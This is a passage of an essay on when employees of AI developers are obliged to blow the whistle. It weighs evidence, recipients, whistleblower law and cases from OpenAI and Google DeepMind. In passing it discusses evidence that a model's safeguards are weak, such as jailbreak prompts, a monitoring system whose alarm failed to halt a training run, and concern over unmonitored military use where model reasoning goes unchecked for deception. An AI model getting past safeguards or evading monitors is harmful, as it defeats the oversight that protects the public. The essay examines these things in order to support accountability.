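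According to NPR, Wang wrote that any remaining employee who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Raising concerns internally and working with outsiders carry separate risks, however. The researchers themselves say the reasons OpenAI gave concerned contact with outsiders and an email account, not reports to managers or the Integrity Line. The dismissals therefore give employees a strong reason to get written permission before talking to an evaluator, but a weaker reason to avoid internal channels.

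Still, Korbak and colleagues say former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and OpenAI's vagueness makes that fear harder to dismiss. The company may have good reasons to keep the details private, such as security or the researchers' own privacy. But an employee who can't tell which conduct got three people fired may reasonably be cautious about all of it, and D3 should take that into account. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The members of Congress asked it to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

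## Evidence, the choice of recipient and the personal cost

Under the Dominant Theory, an evaluator at an AI developer may go outside the company after finding a substantial and specific danger and reporting it to a manager and the board without success. To have a duty to do so, the evaluator also needs evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer (D4) and good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost (D5). Both conditions depend on whom the evaluator tells. A regulator that can demand the test records needs less proof at the start than a reporter does, and the law may protect only the report to the regulator.

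### Convincing someone who cannot run the model

An evaluator's most striking evidence is often a transcript of what someone typed and what the model wrote back. Transcripts are easy to fake, and even a real one can mislead. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a transcript in which it explains how to spread a virus might come from the first attempt or the thousandth. It might also come from a test in which the company had switched off the safeguards.

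An impartial observer would want to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, and how many attempts got past them. If the safeguards failed in 60 of 200 attempts, a spreadsheet listing all 200 is better evidence than the most alarming transcript. The observer would also need to know how much the model's answers add to what anyone could find in a library. Few lawyers or reporters could judge that, so a virologist's opinion may do more to satisfy D4 than many more transcripts would.

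It is usually easier to prove that a company lied than that its model is dangerous. Anyone can see the discrepancy when an internal spreadsheet and the published report give different results. The discrepancy might have an innocent explanation, such as a second round of tests after engineers fixed the problem, but the observer can check for one without knowing how the model works.

Sometimes no single employee has enough evidence. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Boeing, where several whistleblowers had each seen safety hazards. Because they did not know about each other, none could show that the problems were widespread, and the company could dismiss their complaints one at a time.

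D4 also counts evidence that the employee *can get*, but copying files may break security rules and is often easy for the company to detect. A regulator with the power to demand documents may need only the name of the file, the date of the test and a list of the people who ran it. These details would not convince an impartial observer that the danger is real, but they might convince one that it is worth investigating. That should be enough for D4 when the recipient will check the facts before acting, because D4 is meant to keep employees from feeling bound to make baseless accusations. A newspaper that can't check the facts needs evidence that would convince an impartial observer that the danger is real.

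### When the proof is itself dangerous

The best proof that a model's safeguards are weak would be a set of prompts that reliably gets past them. Publishing those prompts, or the details of an unfixed security hole, would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Even if the company had no right to keep such things secret, publishing them could hurt the people the employee wants to protect.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar objection to the Right to Warn letter in June 2024, in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. Achiam agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but wrote that disclosing confidential information from AI companies, "however well-intentioned, can be outright dangerous", and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to do so on their own judgement. He would have preferred a narrower request that covered discussing risk without disclosing confidential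 material.

"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, since *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks staff to avoid unnecessary disclosures and to try any adequate anonymous process first. But where no such process exists, each employee would decide alone what to publish. Achiam is right to worry about that, because a single misjudgement could release a dangerous detail. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI, also thought the letter's demand for no retaliation over confidential disclosures went too far.

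An employee can tell someone outside the company without making the information public, which is the best reply to Achiam. A regulator could receive the prompts in confidence and have its own specialists try them. Where no regulator has the expertise, Saunders proposes an independent organisation with a duty to protect what employees tell it. Ideally, it would be credible enough to warn the public that it had received several concerns and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly, without giving the details.

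Employees can also withhold some details. Wilson and colleagues point out that the results of a safety test may not be a trade secret even if the company's methods are. The evaluator could report that the safeguards failed in 60 of 200 attempts, and share the prompts only if an official asked for them and had a secure way to receive them.

This reply works only if a suitable recipient exists. According to Koch and two co-authors, AI developers signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. That is some progress, but an evaluator who depends on a company's cooperation is not an organisation that any worried employee can approach. Until such an organisation exists, Achiam's objection is a good reason to tell the public only what a warning requires, but not to stay silent.

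Achiam also feared that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later reveal what they had heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into discussions about launches knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that teams can welcome someone who objects in the meeting, but it is weaker evidence about how they would treat someone who might go to the press afterwards. If leaks make it harder for the remaining safety staff to learn of dangers, that should count among the harms of disclosure under D5.

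### Asking for advice without disclosing anything

An evaluator who is unsure whether a result is alarming can ask an outsider without revealing the result. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts through a secure platform. Insiders have a say in choosing the experts and do not reveal confidential information.

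The evaluator could not describe the 200 attempts, but could ask experts what failure rate would worry a biosecurity specialist and whether the attacker's skill matters. If the experts answer that early versions of a model often fail 30% of the time and that developers routinely fix this before release, the evaluator may decide to wait. If they are alarmed, the evaluator has better grounds for thinking that D1 holds, and a clearer idea of what evidence D4 would require. A question that contains no non-public information is not an external disclosure, so the evaluator can ask it without first reporting internally.

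However, the quality of the answer depends on the detail in the question. An evaluator who leaves out a detail that seems unimportant may get false reassurance, but describing an unusual test too precisely may reveal the company's identity, and perhaps the evaluator's own. OpenAI's staff have reason to be careful about asking even a general question, because the company's dismissals in autumn 2026 partly concerned contact with outside safety groups.

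An employee can tell a lawyer more than a reporter. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, has since 2016 given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity therefore does not cover telling a reporter, and it may not cover disclosing a danger that breaks no law. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who take AI cases, often for free.

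### Who can act on a report

To judge whether disclosure would prevent the harm, employees need to know what each recipient is able to do.

| Recipient | What it can receive | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Reports of catastrophic danger or of violations of SB 53 | Documents and testimony; through the courts, penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Office | Reports that a company has broken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Documents, access to the model, fines, and restriction or withdrawal of the model in the EU |
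| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Evidence of securities violations, such as deceiving investors | Documents, testimony and financial penalties |
| Legislators | Almost anything | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena |
| The press | Almost anything, though the source may be breaking a contract or the law | Nothing |

The EU AI Office has the most useful powers for preventing harm, because it can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties after a violation but gives no express power to stop a release. If the evaluator discovers the weakness four days before a launch, a fine the following year would come too late to prevent harm from the release, though a call from the attorney general's office might still persuade the company to wait.

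The SEC has much more experience with whistleblowers. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 of them since 2012. But the SEC protects investors, so the evaluator would have to show that the company had deceived shareholders about a danger to the public. This is possible if the company told investors its safeguards were strong, but much harder if it told them nothing.

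An individual legislator can ask a company questions but can't force it to answer. Koch and his co-authors cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents after they asked. An insider can supply the missing facts, and a committee can then hold hearings or demand documents. Saunders testified to the Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Hearings can lead to better laws, but they seldom stop an imminent launch.

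Newspapers can't compel anything, but they can publish within days and prompt officials to act. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited news reports and complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its "isolated" test environment was isolated. State officials clearly had some interest in the problem, and an employee could have told them about it while there was still time to prevent the breach.

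Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, argues that people have a duty to report wrongdoing to the state only when the state is a dependable recipient, with the will and the power to hold wrongdoers accountable. In the segregated American South, for example, officials had the power to prosecute white people who attacked Black people but systematically failed to do so. Delmas thinks victims and witnesses had no duty to report such crimes to those officials. She adds that when there is little evidence about whether the state is dependable, people have some reason to distrust the authorities, because a state ought to demonstrate that it is.

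To act on a report about AI, the recipient has to be able to understand it. An attorney general may have the legal right to demand a test log but no staff who can interpret it. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts or ready access to them.

New reporting channels have no track record. On Delmas's view, that weakens the duty to use them, so the first few employees to report may be doing more than duty requires. If the agency responds well to them, later employees have a stronger duty to report. Deadlines and published figures help to build a track record. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and generally to give feedback within three months. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 2027.

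Delmas thinks people should tell the public instead when the state is not dependable. She limits this argument to wrongdoing by governments, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable if a company is endangering the public and no authority will investigate. Telling a regulator succeeds only if the regulator stops the wrongdoing, but Delmas thinks informing the public is valuable even if the wrongdoing continues, because informed citizens make better collective decisions. Under the Dominant Theory, this benefit matters only if it helps prevent harm.

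Delmas also expects people to take care over what they release. Newspapers described the surveillance programme that Snowden exposed but didn't publish his whole collection of documents, whereas WikiLeaks put hundreds of thousands of unedited military documents online. An evaluator who goes to the press could similarly describe how often the safeguards failed and withhold the prompts. A confidential report to the regulator is still usually the better first step, because the evaluator can go to a newspaper later if the regulator does nothing, but can't undo publication.

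### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Public disclosure can work quickly, as OpenAI's 2024 dispute over non-disparagement terms showed. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that April and refused to sign the terms. According to the paperwork, he would lose his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, in 60 days. AIWI recounts that he confirmed his refusal on LessWrong on 11 May and put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth.

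The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May. She later said that OpenAI had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI then dropped the clauses. Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July one of its founders said that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

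The agreements worked partly because they were secret. Mowshowitz quotes Jeremy Schlatter, a former OpenAI employee. OpenAI released him from his promise not to criticise the company, but he noticed that he was still barred from mentioning that the promise had existed, so he had to ask permission before saying publicly that he had been released.

This disclosure had advantages that a disclosure about a dangerous model may lack. The proof was a contract that any reader could understand, and publishing it put nobody at risk. OpenAI could fix the problem by changing its paperwork, whereas engineers may not know how to fix a model. The case is good evidence that publicity can change an AI company's policy, but weaker evidence that it can make the company's models safer.

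Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, but he could not have counted on that in April. Few people would call 85% of a family's wealth a reasonable price for the freedom to criticise an employer, so he probably did more than the Dominant Theory requires.

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI also complained to the SEC. According to Wilson and colleagues, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids obstructing reports to the commission about possible securities violations. Five senators wrote to Altman after the complaint, but no outcome from the SEC is publicly known.

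OpenAI had already promised to drop the worst terms before the regulator received the complaint, so it would be unfair to conclude that the press is simply more effective than the regulator. Publicity also did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promises did nothing to stop another developer from proposing equally broad agreements.

### What the law protects

Legal protection affects D5 because it can reduce what an employee stands to lose. Five laws are especially relevant to staff of AI developers.

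| Law | Whom it protects | Reports about | Recipients | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company | Early court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A violation of any law or regulation | Government agencies, and people with authority inside the company | Damages or the job back |
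| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Compensation; the employer must show that it had another reason for its action |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud or a securities violation | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The job back, back pay and damages |
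| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC, including staff of private companies | A securities violation | The SEC | The job back and double back pay; sometimes a reward |

An early version of SB 53 would have protected contractors as well as employees. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

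Section 1102.5 partly protects people whom SB 53 leaves out, such as a product designer who comes across the evaluator's records. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at these companies, because it covers California workers who report a violation of any law. That includes SB 53, so a designer who tells the state that the company violated SB 53 by publishing a false safety statement should be protected, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law would not be. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that most states have this gap, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois seems to be another, since LawAI quotes a statute there that protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith.

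In Europe, the difference between a danger and a violation matters less. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports that a company ignored such a risk is usually reporting a possible breach as well. The AI Office opened a channel for such reports in November 2025, and the EU Whistleblower Directive's protections have covered breaches of the act since August 2026. The directive also protects public disclosure more broadly than American law does, covering people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. It is much less clear how these protections would help someone who lives in San Francisco and works for a Californian company.

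American securities law has stronger remedies, but only for reports about fraud and similar violations. The complaint against OpenAI also tried to apply this law to a safety problem. According to Wilson and colleagues, it treated the company's failure to keep its public safety commitments as a way of misleading investors. They point out the strange consequence that a company which made no safety commitments could develop a dangerous model without giving its staff anything to report under this law.

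When a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, Sarbanes-Oxley begins to apply, and it protects an employee who has told only a supervisor about suspected fraud. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that employees can sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank only if they first reported to the SEC. A listed company must also publish regular reports about its business and risks, so it makes more statements to investors that a hidden danger could render misleading. Staff at Google DeepMind already work for a listed group.

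Listing on a stock exchange can also weaken a company's hold over former employees. Staff of a private company may be able to sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Mowshowitz quotes a 2024 CNBC report that in at least two such sales OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares but limited former employees to $2 million. OpenAI has since said that everyone gets the same offers. Once a company is listed, former employees can usually sell their shares without asking the company, at least after any initial waiting period.

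Congress has considered closing the largest gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. Bullock and Arnold explain that it would protect staff who tell their company or suitable government officials about a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. No employment contract could waive these protections, and an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

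According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health and labor committee, which is responsible for it. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action on the bill after the day it was introduced. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this was the proposal's best chance of a vote, and that the amendment's version also covered contractors. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, had its own whistleblower provisions, but at that point all these protections were still proposals.

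Even the federal bill would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper. AIWI has proposed an amendment that would protect the employee if other reporting had failed or was futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. But in a guide that AIWI published, Ganz and Koch decline to recommend protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. The amendment seems better in principle, because without it an employee whom the regulator ignores has no protected way to warn anyone else. The guide's approach may be better tactically if the bill would lose its support by covering disclosures to the press.

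### How protection can create a duty

Suppose the evaluator finds a flaw that will probably expose thousands of people's medical records. The evidence is good, and the attorney general would probably act on it. But most of the family's savings are in unvested shares, which the evaluator would lose if the company retaliated, and the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that it will. That is arguably too much to risk, so D5 is not met and the evaluator may report the flaw but does not have to.

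Now suppose a new law takes effect. The company's lawyers warn managers not to retaliate, which lowers the chance of retaliation to 20%, and a court would restore the shares in three cases out of four. The chance of losing the shares for good falls from 40% to 5%. The flaw and the evidence haven't changed, but the risk is now reasonable, so the evaluator has a duty to report. Legal protection can also make success more likely. Delmas treats such protection as a sign that the authorities are serious about wrongdoing, and an agency that protects its sources will probably hear from more of them.

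Such laws therefore make employees safer and also increase their obligations. This seems fair, because the people the flaw would hurt never agreed to bear the risk so that the evaluator could avoid it. Because legal protection affects the duty, the duty may also depend on the recipient. If the law protects a report to the attorney general but not a call to a newspaper, the evaluator may be obliged to make the report but only permitted to make the call.

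Protection lowers the cost of whistleblowing only if it covers what the employee would lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An order for back pay might therefore miss roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year if it counted only salary. Courts will probably count equity, but whistleblower laws do not explicitly require this. Companies may also argue that safety researchers who report dangers are only doing their jobs, and so are not whistleblowers.

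Remedies can also come too late. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. Federal law protects aviation whistleblowers, but the official investigation of his retaliation complaint took nearly four years, and another three passed before he gave his deposition. He died before the deposition was over. An employee who expects to wait seven years for a remedy should count the wait among the harms of reporting, even if the law would eventually provide full compensation.

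Reporting can also harm one person more than another who has the same evidence. If the evaluator is in the United States on a work visa, dismissal could mean having to leave the country before a court hears the case. Ganz and Koch recommend letting such employees stay temporarily, but current laws do not reliably protect them. A colleague who is a citizen and has seen the same records may then have a duty to report while the evaluator does not. If the two discuss it, the citizen should be the one to go to the attorney general, and leave the evaluator's name out of the report if possible.

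## Complicity among present and former AI staff

Unlike the Dominant Theory, the Complicity Theory takes no account of retaliation. Under that theory, the duty to disclose depends largely on whether the employee's own work contributes to the wrong, which varies widely among people at the same AI developer.

Take the developer whose model completed three of ten dangerous tasks before a manager changed the published figure to zero. Suppose four employees have seen both figures and know that the change was deliberate:

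- a researcher who made the model more capable
- the safety evaluator who ran the tests
- a communications employee who wrote the launch announcement, which repeats the zero
- an office manager who found the original table in a meeting room

All four justifiably and correctly believe that the company is deceiving the public, so they meet C3, C5 and C6. They learned about it through their work (C1) and chose their jobs freely (C2). A flatmate who works for a rival company and hears about the figure over dinner would fail C1. The four differ only on C4, which requires that their work will contribute to the wrong if they stay silent.

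### What each employee contributes

The evaluator's contribution is the easiest to see. Readers trust the published figure because someone competent ran the tests, just as the town council trusts the water reports because a chemist signed them. Giving those readers the real figure would end the contribution. A second evaluator, who tested the model for some other danger and whose accurate results appear in the same report, may also meet C4, though this is less obvious. Accurate results can make a false one beside them more believable, as Boisjoly's explanations of the booster joints did for Thiokol's managers.

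The communications employee knows nothing about testing, but has probably shown the false figure to more people than anyone else. Donohue thinks we owe it to others to be reasonably accurate and to take care that our conduct doesn't create or confirm false beliefs. The employee met that standard at first by copying the figure from the official report, but would no longer meet it if they left the announcement online after seeing the original table.

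The employee's role also affects whom they should tell. If the communications employee only called a regulator in confidence, readers of the announcement would remain deceived until the regulator acted, so the employee seems to owe the public a correction. A policy employee who had given the figure to three legislators in private would owe the correction to those three. Davis lets employees inform either the public or a suitable representative of the public, but that may be too permissive when the employee knows exactly who believed the false figure.

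The researcher's complicity depends on which wrong is at issue. Without the researcher's work, the model might have failed all ten tasks, and the manager would have had nothing to hide. But improving a model's abilities does not involve lying about them, so the researcher's part in the deception is remote. If the wrong is the release of a model that the company knows to be dangerous, the researcher contributed more directly, by building the capability that makes it dangerous.

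Disclosure would also do less to end the researcher's contribution, because the model could still complete the three tasks after the researcher called a regulator. Davis could reply that the researcher was at least no longer taking part in silence. That reply is hard to accept if the researcher then goes back to work and makes the next model better at the same tasks. A duty not to take part would seem to require giving up some of that work, but C1 to C6 only cover when to disclose.

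Like the payroll clerk at the water-testing firm, the office manager fails C4 and so has no duty to disclose under the Complicity Theory. The office manager might have one under the Dominant Theory, since a photograph of the table would be good evidence. Job title alone doesn't determine complicity, however, because an assistant who knowingly uploads the altered report contributes to the deception more directly than the researcher does.

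### Do safety staff make a dangerous company look responsible?

Some critics of AI developers think that safety staff contribute to wrongdoing even when every result they publish is true.

1. The developer is doing serious wrong by building dangerous models too quickly.
2. It would find this harder if legislators, customers and potential recruits thought it was reckless.
3. Its safety staff help to convince them that it is responsible.
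4. So its safety staff contribute to the wrong.

The first premise is the most controversial, but the third is plausible. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). A reader of those reports could easily have concluded that careful people were in charge.

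The usual reply is that safety work lowers the danger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model in the week Robinson's criticisms appeared, because the model had failed the company's safety tests. Without people to run such tests, the company might have released it.

The argument and the reply can both be right. Under C4, an employee's good work does not offset their contribution to a wrong, so an evaluator who prevents two dangerous releases but makes a third look respectable still contributes to the third. A better question is whether the reassurance that safety staff provide is justified.

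Swimmers at a beach with a dangerous current feel safer when a lifeguard is there, and they are safer, because the lifeguard rescues some of them. There is nothing wrong with that. But if the town has told the lifeguard not to mention the current and the lifeguard stays silent, the swimmers feel safer than they would if they knew about it, and the lifeguard's silence helps to keep them in the water.

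Similarly, safety staff contribute to a deception if their work reassures outsiders much more than it would if outsiders knew what the staff know. Evaluators would do so if several of them had objected to a launch and the company had published their results without their objections. So could some of the employees who, according to Axios, privately doubt that anyone can safely release their companies' strongest models. Disclosure would end this kind of contribution. If the company's report already describes the objections, the staff have nothing to correct, and their work gives outsiders no more confidence than it should.

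Safety staff can also argue that they should stay to influence decisions. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has said that being "at the table" lets him help decide safety issues when they come up. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026, doubts that this influence is large. He points to a contract Google signed with the Pentagon that year, which he says contained no binding concessions to the employees who objected. But Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone contest after an internal ethics review, so objections inside the company sometimes work.

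People who stay also keep access to evidence that outsiders can't get. This is a good reason for a worried evaluator to stay, but only if they are willing to disclose the evidence when it matters.

### Small and replaceable contributions

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It arises in AI development, where hundreds of people may work on a single model. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) discusses the excuses this gives the engineers and data scientists who build AI. It draws on studies in which they saw themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but lacked a strong community that could scrutinise their choices. On that evidence, many of them would not be satisfied with the excuse that they only did their job.

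A small contribution to a large harm can still be serious, so employees can't excuse themselves just because each contributes little. In an earlier example, weak safeguards created a 1% chance of an epidemic that would kill 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths. If 1,000 employees share responsibility equally, each is responsible for a tenth of an expected death. Hardly anyone would take a job that carried a one in ten chance of killing a stranger.

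Equal shares are arbitrary, because the evaluator did more than the office manager. If shares instead depended on the difference each person made, and the company would have released the model without any particular one of them, nobody would be responsible for the 100 expected deaths. More plausibly, people can contribute to something that would have happened anyway. If ten people push a car that nine could have moved, all ten have helped to push it.

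Donohue defends a similar view with an example about promises. Suppose you tell Albert that there is nothing wrong with breaking promises, and the next day he breaks one he made to Cindy. When she accuses you of complicity, you might reply that he would have broken it whatever you said. Donohue doesn't think this excuses you.

The other excuse is that somebody else would do the work. This has some force for the researcher, whose resignation might delay the next model by only a week, but it is a much weaker excuse for silence. The company can hire someone to run next month's tests, but the new evaluator will not know that last month's figure was false. When only four people have seen the original table, each of them is hard to replace as a source.

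If 200 people have seen a problem, each can reasonably hope that someone else will speak up, and perhaps nobody will. An employee could ask a few trusted colleagues whether any of them has reported it.

Some employees are also much harder to replace than others. While planning how to change Google's policy, Turner guessed that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten people it could not easily replace might be enough. He eventually focused on one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He thought a larger group would be fragile, because Google could offer retention bonuses to a few members, and the rest would then doubt that leaving would achieve anything. If he is right, "someone else would do my job" is a poor excuse for the most senior staff, who often also contribute the most.

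### Who is free to leave

An engineer who earns half a million dollars a year and has offers from two rival companies is clearly a voluntary member of the organisation, as C2 requires. Turner writes that people who leave a leading AI company often join another and usually get a large bonus for doing so. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account.

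An engineer on a work visa also chose to join the company, but may be less free to leave. Losing the job could mean taking two children out of school and moving to another country. Still, the engineer's membership isn't simply involuntary, because another employer might sponsor a new visa within a few months. The visa is therefore a better excuse for waiting than for permanent silence. C2 doesn't account for this, since an employee either meets it or doesn't. A more sensible approach would let the difficulty of leaving reduce how much the employee has to sacrifice.

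Unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay long enough, are a weaker excuse, because someone who stays another year to collect $1 million is choosing the money. A threat to cancel shares that the employee has already earned, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, is more coercive. But that threat pressures people to keep quiet after they leave, not to stay, so it affects what they would lose by disclosing more than it affects C2.

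Stock also affects how outsiders judge people who leave. After Robinson published his criticisms, some users of X argued that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to reveal how much stock they own and how much they have sold. A former employee who has become rich can speak out more easily than one who is struggling to pay rent. But someone who still holds a lot of stock loses money if the criticism hurts the company, which is a reason to take that criticism more seriously.

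### How long past work contributes

Even if C2 covers former staff who were voluntary members when they did the work, C4 requires that the work still contribute to the wrong, perhaps a year later.

Some of a former employee's work will stop having an effect. If the company retires a model, an evaluator's results no longer persuade anyone to use it. A researcher's training method may have an effect for longer, because the company can use it in one model after another. Documents can last longest. An announcement may stay online for years, and a safety framework continues to reassure people until the company replaces it, even if everyone who drafted it has left.

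Former employees also know less about the company as time passes. An evaluator who left in March may be sure that the figure in the February report was false, but can't know in December whether the company has privately corrected it for the customers who relied on it. C5 would then require the evaluator to check, perhaps by writing to the company, before claiming that the deception continues.

### Alex Turner leaves Google DeepMind

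Turner resigned after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports he quotes, the contract says that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Turner also guesses that the military would run the models on isolated servers, where no trained person would check their reasoning for signs of deception, and this worries him.

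Turner says he spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never did. He did not talk to reporters during this campaign.

After leaving, he published several of his own messages and described how the people he approached responded. He withheld the full text of the petition and the details of a lunch with Dean, and he did not quote anyone's private words without permission. He says this meant cutting material that would have supported his argument, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

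Google's managers told staff that supplying its commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Hassabis said in an interview that the benefits of such work had to substantially outweigh the harms, and that the company's principles had not changed. Turner replies that Google removed the explicit bans on weapons and surveillance from those principles in February 2025. This does seem to be a change, but a company can change its principles without doing serious wrong.

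Whether Turner met C3 depends on whether the deal was a serious wrong, and people reasonably disagree about what a company may sell to an elected government. Even if Turner was right that it was, and his research helped to improve Google's models, disclosure could not have ended his contribution, because newspapers had reported the deal before he resigned. When everyone already knows about a wrong, an employee can stop taking part only by refusing to do the work. The principle behind Davis's theory therefore supports Turner's resignation, but the six conditions add little because they concern revealing what others don't know.

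His account does reveal how Google handled an objection from one of its own researchers. That could matter to colleagues who stay because they believe they can influence such decisions.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

*The Atlantic* published Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) says he led transparency work on the company's safety team. The essay appeared shortly after news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two.

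Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that get larger as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster.

Most of this is opinion, but the essay also contains some facts about the company. According to a Chinese-language summary, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. He also described how a monitoring system once raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and the training run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI had not already made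 the incident public, this was a small disclosure as well as a criticism.

OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures would address some of the failures Robinson described, but better monitoring would not necessarily keep a company from moving too fast.

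It is unclear whether Robinson met C3. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", which sounds more like a complaint about carelessness than an accusation of wrongdoing. Carelessness can be a serious wrong when enough lives are at stake, as in drunk driving, but Robinson met C3 only if he believed that this carelessness was a serious wrong.

C4 is easier to apply to him. Nothing in the coverage of his essay suggests that he thought any of the 12 safety reports was false. But reports like these may have led readers to think OpenAI was careful enough, and he had come to believe it was not. If they did, his past work was still supporting an impression he thought was mistaken.

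### Is public criticism enough?

An employee can correct a *general* impression without revealing anything confidential. People who trusted OpenAI partly because of the reports Robinson oversaw now know that he thinks the company is not careful enough. On the Complicity Theory, he seems to have owed them nothing more, unless he also knew of a particular deception. A safety researcher whose work had only made a company look responsible could have met the same obligation by signing the Right to Warn letter.

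Such criticism is more informative than it may seem. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. According to Michigan Public, she wrote that OpenAI had announced the agreement before sufficiently defining the limits on certain uses. An outsider could have suspected this, but the objection is stronger coming from someone who worked there. A resignation with a stated reason therefore does more to end complicity than a quiet one.

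General criticism is not enough when the employee's work supports a specific falsehood. If the evaluator resigned and wrote an essay about the company's reckless culture, readers might trust the company less but would still believe that the model had failed all ten dangerous tasks. Davis's theory requires employees to reveal what they know, so the evaluator would have to reveal that the model completed three of the tasks. The evaluator could do so without describing the tasks or how the model completed them, but would still be disclosing confidential information.

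## One invented case judged by both theories

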